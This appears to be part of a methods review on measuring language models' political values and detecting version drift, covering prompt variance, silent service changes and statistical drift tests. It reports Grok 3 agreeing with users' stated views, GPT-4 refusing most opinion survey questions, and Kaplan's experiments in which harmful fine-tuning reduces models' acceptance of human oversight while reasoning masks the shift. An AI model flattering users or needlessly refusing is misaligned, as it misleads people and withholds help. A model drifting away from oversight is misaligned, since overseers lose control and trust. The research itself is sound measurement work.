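A study with a single prompt can't measure variance between prompts, so all the variance except run-to-run noise is attributed to the models. That is why Sakhawat and colleagues could attribute 90% and 96% of the variance to model identity in their main experiment, which used a single template. In a study with extreme personas, any difference between models looks small. The percentages depend on the prompts used, so they don't apply to language models in general or to studies with different prompts.

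Bućan and colleagues concede that the large share for personas is partly by construction, since they wrote the personas to span the political space. They argue that the small share for models is not, because a model that resisted the personas would have raised it. That is a fair point about resistance, but ordinary differences between the models' default positions would still have looked tiny next to such strong instructions. The 88% and 93% mainly show that the models follow instructions to adopt a persona, and they are weak evidence of how far an innocent rewording would move a default score.

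One of their control experiments is more relevant to that question. To test whether prompt length mattered, they gave DeepSeek a neutral 228-word persona with no political content. Its position moved by 3.9 points on scales from 0 to 100, compared with 37.8 for the extreme personas. On a 20-point axis, a 3.9-point shift would be about 0.8 points, as large as the shifts between wordings in the older models.

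The tiny share of variance that Sakhawat and colleagues attribute to wording may also be too reassuring, because it includes only the part of a wording's effect that is the same for every model. In the results of Röttger and colleagues, "perceives" was the most left-wing wording for Mistral and the least left-wing for GPT-3.5. Opposite shifts like these cancel in that wording's average, so the analysis counts them as leftover variance. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, model and wording together explain 97.4% of the variance, which leaves 2.6% for model-specific wording effects and run-to-run noise combined. If the seven models' scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, that remainder would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, which is small next to the differences between those models but large enough to matter for two models half a point apart. Readers need the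 standard deviations in points as well as the percentages to judge stability.

### Where answers stay consistent

The main evidence that models answer consistently comes from *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024). The study used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. GPT-4 wrote the questions, the paraphrases and the translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Moore, Deshpande and Yang compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and languages. Large models, with at least 34 billion parameters, were fairly consistent on all four. On paraphrases and related questions, they were about as consistent as the 165 people who took the same test, or more so.

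Chat models answered consistently about women's rights and income inequality but changed their answers about euthanasia and religious freedom. Answers were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving or national parks, than on controversial ones. Consistency across related questions was more than twice as high on uncontroversial topics for Llama 3 70B, but only about 17% higher for GPT-4o. Some of the inconsistency is reasonable, since a person might think euthanasia morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it.

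The comparison with people favors the models, because Moore and colleagues measured how much the probabilities that a model gave to each option changed between versions of a question, but recorded each person's answer as a single choice. A model that puts 55% on "yes" for one paraphrase and 55% on "no" for the next is scored as almost perfectly consistent, while an equally undecided person who says yes and then no is scored as completely inconsistent. The same effect may partly explain why models without assistant training seemed more consistent than chat models, if their probabilities were closer to an even split on every topic.

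Moore and colleagues disagree with Röttger and colleagues less than it seems. Moore's group tested larger models, averaged over many paraphrases instead of comparing the two most distant, and used probabilities instead of greedy answers. Their paraphrases reworded the question but not the instruction that forces an answer. They also found small models less dependable, and most of the models under 34 billion parameters favoured options in certain positions.

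Newer results show wide differences between models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how closely models' survey answers agreed when prompts were reworded, using Cohen's κ (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance). GPT-4o averaged 0.96 and Mistral Large 0.95, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.80, Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.76 and Falcon 3 only 0.52. Robustness evidently does not always improve with each generation. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English. The overall shape of each model's profile mostly stayed the same across the two languages, although some dimensions shifted.

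### Changing the instrument

All the rewordings so far keep the same test. When Barmettler replaced the Swiss voting advice questionnaire with real referenda, the usual left–right pattern of agreement reversed. Agreement with the left-wing Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, and agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by only 6. The pattern shifted in the same direction for all eight models, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible with eight models.

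Barmettler thinks the most productive explanation is that the referenda concern concrete proposals, while the questionnaire concerns principles. Left-wing parties recommended "yes" to more of the changes on the ballot, so a model that rejects proposals out of caution will seem to move towards the centre-right without any change in its politics. Grok and Mistral, which rejected nearly everything, fit this explanation. Extra arguments can't be the cause, because the questionnaire prompts contained arguments for and against, while the main referendum prompts contained only a short summary. The models also gave the same answer on 81% to 96% of the referenda whether they saw the summary, more background or the full text.

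The language of the questions affected some models much more than others. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referenda, Llama on 58% and Mistral on 50%. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure excludes the 42% of questions it refused. Counting those refusals as "no" would lower it to about 48%.

Two questionnaires can measure different things even when their axes have similar labels. Across the 26 models tested by Sakhawat and colleagues, the economic axis of the Political Compass correlated at above 0.9 with the economic axes of two other political tests. Its social axis had almost no correlation (0.03) with the authority axis of one of them, SapplyValues, but correlated at 0.72 with the same test's axis of cultural progressivism. Calling a model "libertarian" based on the Political Compass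 may therefore mostly describe its views on culture. Averaging over wordings doesn't fix this, because each rewording keeps the content of the test's statements.

### Choosing configurations and averaging over them

Researchers should choose configurations to suit the claim they want to make. For a claim about a model's default answers, the pool should contain prompts that a reader would accept as the same question but that vary in the features known to affect answers. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, tested which features matter on 13 small open models with two personality questionnaires. They crossed five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona's description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the answer symbols. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or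 the item. For a substantial share of the items, these meaning-preserving changes together explained more of the variation than the differences between personas did.

A researcher who paraphrases only the statements could therefore miss the larger effects. Language also has a large effect in Political Compass studies, and Debevc and colleagues found it to be among the strongest factors. A practical pool might combine five instructions, two option orders, three sets of answer symbols and two positions for the options, which makes 60 configurations. A random or evenly spread sample of 20 is enough if every version of every factor appears about equally often. Someone should also read the paraphrases to check that they keep the original meaning. Moore and colleagues did this for 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics and removed three.

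Option order is the easiest factor to balance. Half the runs can list the options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and the other half in reverse. If a preference for early options adds 0.4 points to the score in one order and subtracts 0.4 in the other, averaging the two scores cancels the effect, and half the difference between them gives its size. The answer symbols should vary independently of the order, because otherwise a preference for the letter A can't be told apart from a preference for the first position.

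The Political Compass places a model that tends to agree with any statement away from the centre. Reversing the options does not correct this, so the test also needs negated versions of the statements. Hartmann and colleagues tried these on ChatGPT in 2023, and according to Röttger and colleagues, the model looked considerably more centrist on the negated test. Sakhawat and colleagues object that a changed statement no longer belongs to the original instrument and would need validating again. This is a good reason to use the original statements for comparisons with published human scores, but it does not justify skipping the negated ones as a check.

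When prompts change the question, it is better to report their scores side by side than to average them. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, GPT-5 scored about −1.07 on the Political Compass by default and +0.47 when the asker was a conservative Republican, on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). The mean of −0.30 describes neither situation. Röttger and colleagues recommend using prompts that resemble the model's actual use and limiting claims to the settings tested. Khan and colleagues suggest registering the design in advance. Fixing the list of configurations before seeing any results also prevents a researcher from keeping only the wordings that give a striking score.

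For a fixed total number of runs, one run per configuration gives the smallest error, but it can't separate the wording effect from run-to-run noise. Two runs of each of 20 configurations can, with an error of about 0.16 in the example above. The variance of the 20 configuration means is then b² + s²/2. If their standard deviation is 0.70 and s is 0.5, b² is 0.49 − 0.125, and b is about 0.6. Five configurations are too few for this, because the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from five values runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, compared with about 0.8 to 1.5 times from 20 values.

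The published result should include the mean over configurations, both standard deviations and the answers to each statement by configuration. If a model opposes tariffs in all 20 configurations, a researcher can reasonably report that as its usual answer. If it opposes them in 12 and supports them in eight, the result is the split, which further runs of any one prompt would hide.

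## What changes when the model version changes

A researcher who fixes the temperature, repeats every question and balances the wording can still get a different result a month later because the system behind the model's name has changed. *Version drift* is a change in measured values caused by a change in the model or the system that serves it. It can happen in three ways, some much easier for outsiders to detect than others.

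A new named release, such as Grok 4.3 after Grok 3, is the easiest change to see. Users know they have switched, and researchers can test the two releases side by side for as long as the provider offers both.

A provider can also point an alias at a new snapshot, so the same code then sends requests to a different model. Requesting the dated snapshot by its identifier prevents this.

Finally, the provider can change the service around the model, including the system prompt, the routing that decides which model handles a request, the tools the model can use and how much reasoning it does. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, note that companies do not consistently disclose changes to system prompts, and that two online services advertising the same model can behave differently because they use different *guardrails*, the filters on a model's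 inputs and outputs. Someone using a chat website can do little to rule such changes out.

### New named releases

Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, warn that providers update commercial models so quickly and often so quietly that a bias profile may be out of date the day after someone measures it. Their framework for tracking political bias across GPT versions starts by locking the model.

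Four of the five researchers had already compared two model versions in an earlier study. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski et al., 2024) gave the Political Compass 100 times each to the snapshots gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314. On the economic and social axes, GPT-3.5 averaged (−6.59, −6.07) and GPT-4 averaged (−5.40, −4.73). The researchers describe GPT-4's bias as "slightly, but negligibly" less pronounced. The economic gap of 1.19 points is about 13 times its standard error, so the difference is real for this prompt, whether or not it is negligible.

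The shift in economic score may not be a change of opinion, though. Across all the settings in the study, GPT-3.5 chose a "strongly" option for 31% of its answers and GPT-4 for 3%. That drop of 28 percentage points equals about five of the 18 economic statements. Moving from "strongly agree" to "agree" shifts the score by roughly 0.37 points, so five such moves towards the centre would add up to about 1.9 points. GPT-4 could therefore have reached its score without switching between agreement and disagreement on any statement.

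Studies also disagree about the direction of drift. *“Turning right”?*, which ran more than 3,000 tests on several ChatGPT versions, found that newer versions stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant but moved significantly to the right. *POW* found that later models from most providers were further left.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) offer a clue to why this happens in *Same Model, Different Politics?*. They gave three generations of OpenAI models the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass and repeated the test in French. The table shows the average economic scores. The French row is the English score plus the English-to-French shift they report.

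| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.77 | −1.86 | −3.65 | 0.90 to the right |
| Spanish | −1.72 | −2.15 | −3.34 | 0.43 to the left |
| French | −0.52 | −2.53 | −3.75 | 2.01 to the left |

The scores of OpenAI's models moved right between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English tests but left in Spanish and French tests. The direction in English also depends on which later version is compared with GPT-3.5. GPT-4o scored 0.90 points further right, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.89 points further left.

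Some results hold in all three languages. GPT-5.2 is the furthest left, and each generation is more libertarian on the social axis than the one before.

The scores average over six system prompts, one neutral and five describing Argentine political identities such as a Peronist or a libertarian, so they depend partly on how well each model version plays a role. This ability improved a great deal between early versions. Weber and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 landed in the wrong quadrant when told to answer as an authoritarian leftist or a libertarian rightist, while GPT-4 landed in the correct one for all four roles. Some of the apparent drift from GPT-3.5 onwards may therefore come from better role-play. Each combination of model, language and prompt was also run only three times.

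An average score can also stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. Timoneda compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. In both rounds, scripted users revealed their views on abortion over several messages, asked whether it should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

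Grok 3 rarely took a position until users pressed it a second time. It then answered 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones. When it did take a position, it agreed with the user, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 took positions from the first question. It no longer agreed with liberal users, for whom its answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still agreed with conservatives, averaging 3.58 for moderately conservative users and 0.83 for strongly conservative ones.

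The two releases average 5.10 and 4.72 if refusals are scored as the midpoint, and most researchers would call that no change. The comparison shows that Grok's behaviour changed between releases, but not whether xAI intended the change. The February conversations were not part of the preregistered study.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared many more releases, measuring how evenly models treat opposing political sides instead of which positions they take. They gave each model matching requests about subjects from opposite sides, such as arguing that socialism is bad and that capitalism is bad, and GPT-5.5 judged the replies. *Sentiment consistency* is high when the model uses similar rhetoric for both sides, and *helpfulness consistency* is high when its replies do what the user asked. The table shows scores for some of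 the releases, in per cent.

| Release | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6 | 24.4 | 36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.4 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | 42.6 | 86.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4 | 50.8 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 57.2 |
| Grok 3 | 30.4 | 78.5 | 54.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 48.4 |

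Scores don't rise or fall steadily from one version to the next. OpenAI's average rose 24 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, fell almost 22 points by GPT-5.2, and then recovered more than half of the loss. A result for GPT-5 is therefore a poor guide to GPT-5.2, even though the names suggest a minor update. The two components, sentiment and helpfulness, can also move in opposite directions. Claude 3 Opus has the best sentiment score and the worst helpfulness score of any Claude release in the full table, probably because a model that hedges about everything treats both sides alike.

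Some of these gaps are more robust than others. Phan and colleagues used five phrasings of the request, and Grok 4.1 Fast beat Grok 4.3 on both measures under every one. But the sentiment score of Grok 4.1 Fast ranged from 18 to 71 depending on the phrasing, so a comparison that used a different phrasing for each release could have reversed the order. Part of this gap may also be a difference between product lines, since "Fast" marks a separate variant.

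### When the name stays the same

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known early study of version drift. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered to customers under the same general names. The share of opinion survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June, mostly because the later version objected that the questions were subjective.

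GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both March and June, but 27% of the opinions it gave changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also ran each version twice and found that 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. Random variation can therefore account for only about 5 of the 27 percentage points. Many later studies of drift omit this check, so readers can't tell how much of the reported change came from the update.

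Comparing a model's answers on two dates can't show when they changed or whether the change was sudden. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) queried twelve models almost daily from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and 22 prompt variations, which gave 12,606 queries, and added 32 questions from existing benchmarks. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, the project collected over 16 million responses, enough to run the full set of questions on every model about 105 times.

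Cen and colleagues asked some questions about the state of the campaign, which a model with internet access should answer differently as events unfold, and others unrelated to the news. If answers to the second group change, the likely cause is a change in the model or its service. The researchers turned the responses into *embeddings* (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content) and tracked these over time. They found both gradual drifts and abrupt steps. Some steps coincided with announced updates, including a change of the GPT-4o checkpoint, and others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but appeared across many questions.

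Embeddings register any change in a text, including its length and style. A step in this measure is good evidence that something in the system changed, but not that the model's political position did. Testing that would require scoring the saved answers from before and after the step.

In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) measured the political positions of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by asking them 200 questions every week for 36 weeks. The questions covered 12 political topics and drew on real changes in regulation. The answers were generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, more on some topics and for some models than for others. The shifts often coincided with new releases, so a smooth trend line through the 36 weeks would hide some abrupt changes between versions.

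The models also hedged more over time, which may explain some of the drift. If a model's answers lean slightly left and it starts qualifying them more, its average will move right even if it never takes a right-wing position. GPT-4's loss of "strongly" answers would have had the same effect on the Political Compass.

Weekly monitoring can also catch changes that soon disappear. Metaxa leads AI Watchman, which asks language models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated a bill restricting abortion medication, the project recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals of prompts about abortion. A week later the rate was back to normal. Metaxa and Engler say that such data can't prove what caused the change but may reflect a company's policy decisions. A study that tested GPT-5 once before that week and once after it would have missed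 the rise.

### Five chatbots over thirty days

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) has the most detailed record of changes in the service around the model. Vasilyev used ordinary chat websites, where the provider controls the model version, the system prompt and the tools. From 13 September to 12 October 2026 he tested five configurations: Mistral's Vibe in its Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort, and Claude Opus 5 at high and maximum effort.

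Each chatbot judged 40 actions by US presidents from Obama to Trump's second term and 15 hypothetical reforms, such as expanding the House of Representatives. It scored each action from −5 to +5 for its effect on Americans' wellbeing over 50 years and each reform from 1 to 5 for the size of its benefit. It also gave its confidence and a short comment. Vasilyev ran both lists twice a day in fresh temporary chats, with the second run straight after the first, for a total of 600 runs and 16,500 judgments.

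Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for the Claude and Gemini configurations and by 0.55 for Mistral. Different models differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, but the two reasoning-effort settings of Opus 5 differed by only 0.38, about as much as two runs at the same setting.

Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than runs on the same day. Vasilyev thinks the main reason is that he shuffled the items every day but kept the order the same within a day. His same-day figures therefore leave out variation from item order and slightly underestimate ordinary noise. After the first day, the differences grew slowly. For every configuration except Mistral, answers 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the answers of different providers' models differed on the same day.

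Against this fairly calm background, three changes stand out.

| Chatbot | Affected days | What changed in the answers | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18–21 and 23–24 September | Comments grew from 71 to 83 characters. Reform scores fell from 3.67 to 3.41. | A different knowledge cutoff, but only on asking |
| Mistral | From 27 September | Comments on actions grew from 31 to 90 characters. The average size of action scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and confidence from 4.05 to 2.92. | A renamed menu option, then the loss of the Think option |
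| Opus 5 (maximum effort) | 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21 September | The average size of action scores fell from 2.89 to 1.97. Scores of exactly zero rose from 2.5% to 14.3%. | Nothing |

Vasilyev found the Sonnet change because he asked the Claude models every day for their *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which their training data end. Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 but on six days gave August 2026. On those days it also wrote longer comments, rated the reforms as less contested among experts and gave twice as many zero scores to the presidential actions. The size of its action scores barely changed. On 22 September, in the middle of this period, the model again reported January, and the length of its comments and its ratings of expert disagreement returned to their usual levels that day. This one-day reversal is stronger evidence than the very small p-values, which treat the days as independent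 even though neighbouring days may resemble each other for other reasons. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic served a different model or configuration under the same name.

The change in Mistral's results had a documented cause. The company was moving accounts to a redesigned product, and Vasilyev's account switched on 27 September. The old Think mode ran on Mistral's Magistral reasoning models, and the company does not state which model runs the new one. The new system was more consistent between runs, and its action scores lay 40% closer to the average of the other four configurations. Because the change happened in a single step, a trend line fitted to the month would wrongly suggest a steady drift towards milder judgments.

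The Opus episode is the most troubling for anyone who measures values, because it showed only in the model's judgments. The model gave its usual knowledge cutoff every day, its comments stayed the same length, and Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed since July. Scores at both effort settings moved together, which suggests a shared cause. They returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and the cause remains unknown. Vasilyev had picked out the five unusual days by looking at the data, so he tested a cruder split, comparing all the days before the release with all the days from the release onward. Eleven of the 12 measures still differed significantly.

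The episodes of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 overlapped on three days. Anthropic may have been changing its systems ahead of the release, but nothing public confirms this.

Vasilyev concludes that the judgments are fairly robust despite the three changes. All five configurations gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive average scores and both Trump administrations negative ones, and they ranked the four in the same order. Two configurations gave the same action scores of opposite sign on the same day in only 4.3% of comparisons. On average, 94% of an action's scores lay within one point of its median, including scores from the days when the services had changed.

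This conclusion holds for the direction and ranking of the judgments but less well for their strength. When the average size of a set of scores falls by 0.92 points, the scores must have moved by at least that much on average, so on the unusual days Opus 5 at maximum effort differed from its usual answers by at least as much as different models differ from each other. A researcher who tested it once, on 18 September, would have described a distinctly more neutral model than one who tested it in October.

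The study has other limits. Three of the five configurations came from Anthropic, each list had one prompt, and Claude Opus 5 helped choose the items. Agreement between models may also reflect shared training data, and Vasilyev says that robust judgments are not necessarily correct. He advises users to check any judgment that matters with more than one chatbot and on more than one day.

### After a model is retired

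A version change harms reproducibility most when the old version is no longer available. While both versions are available, a researcher who notices a difference can repeat the test on the old one, add runs or try another wording. Once the old version is retired, the researcher has only its saved answers to work with.

Timoneda could compare the two Grok releases only because he had run the same script on Grok 3 and kept the conversations. Researchers can no longer query Grok 3, and in every conversation in the February archive the user revealed something about their views. Nobody can now find out how Grok 3 would have answered a user who revealed nothing under the same script, or whether Grok's default position on abortion changed between the releases.

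Researchers also can't measure noise once a model is retired. The ChatGPT versions of December 2022 are gone, so nobody can now find out how much of the shift in Rozado's quizzes was chance. If a study reports a single run of a retired model, the error bar can't be estimated directly, and the best substitute is the spread across repeated runs of a similar model.

Later researchers can still rescore saved answers with a new scoring rule or a different treatment of refusals. If a language model does the scoring, its version may also change. Timoneda used the same judge, GPT-5.5, to score both Grok archives. If a newer judge had scored the second archive, part of the difference might have come from the judges. The four judges that Phan and colleagues tried gave Grok 4.3 average consistency scores ranging from 42.1% to 51.8%, a gap larger than many of those between neighbouring releases.

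The easiest way for researchers to prepare for a model version's retirement is to test the old and new versions in the same week, with identical items and configurations. This overlap lets later studies link their results to earlier ones. Researchers can also choose a model that will remain available throughout the study. Timoneda chose Claude Opus 4.8 over the newer Claude Fable 5 because his access to Fable 5 would have ended before he finished collecting data.

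Metaxa and Engler propose continuous monitoring, a more ambitious solution, because researchers can never recover answers to questions they did not ask at the time. Their early results suggest repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. For the 62 statements of the Political Compass, 20 repeats a week would come to about 64,000 requests per model per year, even with only one wording and one language. Because that is a lot for a single research group, Metaxa and Engler want universities and foundations to share the infrastructure.

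Open models avoid much of the problem, since anyone who has stored the weights can run an old version again. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Moving Target* to audit twelve checkpoints of open chat models. They criticise model documentation that quotes scores on trustworthiness tests without the date of measurement, which is common, and developers' routine practice of carrying the same score over from one checkpoint to the next. Readers then can't tell which version a score came from, which makes version drift harder to see.

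## Testing whether a version has really changed

If a model scores half a point further left in June than in March, the cause could be chance, a difference in how the researcher ran the test, or a new version. A researcher who still has access to the old version can run the same test on it twice. The gap between those two runs shows how far scores move when nothing has changed, and the difference between versions has to be clearly larger than that gap to count as a real change.

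The most detailed worked example is *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) by Jerry Kaplan, a computer science lecturer at Stanford. Kaplan deliberately altered two open models and tested how well a set of questions detected the change. The method comes from an earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which tested whether running a model more efficiently makes its answers worse.

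### The procedure in order

1. Fix the items, configurations, sampling settings and scoring rule, and decide how large a difference would matter.
2. Run the whole probe twice on the old version.
3. Compare those two runs with each other. This is the *null test*.
4. Run the probe on the new version under the same settings, as close in time as possible.
5. Compare the two versions item by item and calculate an interval for the average difference.
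6. Report the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true difference that the design would reliably find.

Some of the settings in the first step are easy to overlook, such as the current date in a system prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) moved that date by one day and changed nothing else. In the median case, 4.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong, about as many as after a change of batch size (4.2%). On the Political Compass, 4.3% would be two or three of the 62 statements, although opinion questions may be more or less sensitive than questions with a right answer.

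A null test compares two runs of the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero even if the scorer is biased, because the same bias applies to both runs, so any measured gap should be noise. If the gap is much larger than expected, something in the test itself is probably wrong. Averaging the two runs also halves the noise variance that the old version contributes to the later comparison with the new one.

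In step 5, the researcher subtracts the old answer from the new answer to the same item in the same configuration. This removes the item's usual tendency toward a particular answer and reveals changes that don't show up in a total score. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score across seven traits fell by 2.6 percentage points, well within the noise, but the score for one trait fell by about 18 points.

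### What the null test read

Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. The main questions covered two traits, self-interest (whether the model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't require) and acceptance of human oversight. Each trait had 30 question stems with six paraphrases per stem, or 180 probes. Another 35 questions were plainly harmful requests. A separate language model labelled each reply as aligned or not, and the score was the percentage of aligned replies.

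Kaplan collected two samples from each of 40 combinations of model version and settings. On self-interest, the signed difference between the two samples averaged 0.6 percentage points, and the typical difference in either direction was about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in one case for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

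These samples came from the same server session, so they leave out some ordinary variation. The unmodified Qwen model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Someone testing a hosted model should therefore spread the baseline runs over several days, or the null test will make the instrument look more precise than it is. Vasilyev's same-day runs also left out some variation, because both used the same item order.

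Passing the null test isn't enough either, since a probe that always returned the same score would pass it. Kaplan therefore also induced drift of known strength by further training both models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The reference was the same model trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of the extra training. When all the answers were harmful, Qwen's self-interest score fell by 12 points with reasoning on, so the probe can detect a real change.

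The smallest shift that Kaplan could detect in 80% of experiments depended on how varied the model's answers were:

| Model | Typical aligned rate on self-interest | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 95% | about 3 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 85% | 6.5 to 8 points |
| Llama | 63% | 8 to 11 points |

For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Reducing it to 5 points for the two noisier cases would take 50 to 140 stems instead of 30.

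Most of the noise in the self-interest comparisons came from the tested models, whose own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability, compared with 2% to 16% for the labelling model. When the labelling model scored 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. The earlier Kaplan study found that judge noise was similarly small, at 8% of the variance, for a judge that rated quality on a seven-point scale. Adding more questions would therefore improve precision far more than using a better judge.

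### Why paraphrases are not independent

Kaplan's 180 probes per trait do not amount to 180 separate pieces of evidence. A model that accepts being shut down under one wording will usually accept it under the other five. The *design effect* measures how much this overlap inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of paraphrases per stem and ρ is the correlation between answers to paraphrases of the same stem. With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3.5, so 180 probes carry about as much information as 51 independent ones. Treating all 180 as independent would give an interval about half as wide as it should be.

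Extra paraphrases soon add little information. With 30 stems and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to paraphrases of the same stem, even an unlimited number of paraphrases would give only as much information as 60 independent questions, while doubling the number of stems doubles the information. Paraphrases are still useful for averaging out the effect of wording.

Kaplan measured design effects from 0.9 to 3.0, with the largest where the drift was largest. This makes sense for paired comparisons, because subtracting the old answers from the new ones removes the lean that paraphrases of one stem share, but the differences within a stem still resemble each other if the new version has changed more on some stems than on others. To allow for this, Kaplan calculated the intervals by resampling whole stems, with all their paraphrases, 10,000 times.

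### Showing that nothing important changed

As with temperature settings, researchers who want to claim that nothing important changed have to set an *equivalence margin* (the largest difference that would not matter, in either direction) in advance and show that the confidence interval for the difference between versions lies within it. They usually use a 90% interval, which gives the same result as two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit of the margin.

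The earlier Kaplan study set its margin in advance, at 0.3 points on the seven-point quality scale. With 220 prompts, a typical 95% interval extended about 0.11 points either way. A model with its weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 passed the test, but the 3-bit version and two shortcuts that skipped some of the model's layers did not pass.

The later study is less strict because Kaplan did not fix its reference margin of 5 percentage points before measuring. After training on 75% harmful answers, Qwen with reasoning on shifted by −1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9, which lies inside the margin. After training on 25% harmful answers, the same model with reasoning off shifted by −4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. This interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin, so the test did not detect a change or provide evidence of stability.

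Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, call margins taken from the data "exclusion bounds". These bounds rule out effects above a certain size but do not show that two versions are equivalent, because anyone who has already seen an interval can choose a margin just wide enough to contain it.

Demonstrating equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of the same size. For an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the versions are identical, the margin has to be about 2.9 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for detecting a difference. If single runs of the Political Compass have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, showing that two versions agree within half a point takes about 18 runs of each, and showing agreement within a quarter of a point takes about 69.

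### The reasoning setting is part of the measurement

Kaplan's most surprising result is that the same altered model could look unchanged or badly changed, depending on whether it reasoned before answering. The table shows how far Qwen's self-interest score shifted, in percentage points, from that of the version trained on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
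|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

When a model is trained on 75% harmful answers, a test finds no shift with reasoning on but a 30-point shift with reasoning off. The model's internal activity supports the second result, since a measure linked to power-seeking had already moved 71% of the way to its value in the version trained only on harmful answers. In a separate experiment at the same 75% level, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the shift from 21 points to 5.

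Reasoning also raised the aligned rate of the version trained on correct answers from 84% to 97%, which leaves less room for differences. Kaplan points out that this can explain only part of a 30-point gap. Another possibility is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly, but the study didn't test this.

A provider could therefore shift a model's measured values just by shortening its reasoning, without changing the weights. So researchers should test old and new versions at the same reasoning setting, and with reasoning both on and off where the service allows it. They should also report what they did with replies that ran out of tokens. Kaplan discarded these in the main experiments and asked again, which probably hid some of the drift.

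The study is a limited guide to political or moral values. Both models have only 8 to 9 billion parameters, and the drift came from deliberate training on bad advice instead of a provider's ordinary update. The traits also had an agreed good answer, unlike most political questions. The procedure applies to value probes, but the detection limits of 3 to 11 points do not, so each probe needs its own null test.

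### Steps, trends and shuffled days

With daily scores, researchers can also check whether a change came all at once, as after an update, or built up slowly. They can fit a straight line to the scores, then fit one average before a certain date and another after it, and see which leaves smaller errors. If the change was a single step, the scores should show little slope on either side of that date. Mistral's scores in Vasilyev's daily record match this pattern. On five of eight measures, the range of daily scores after the switch to the new product did not overlap the range before it.

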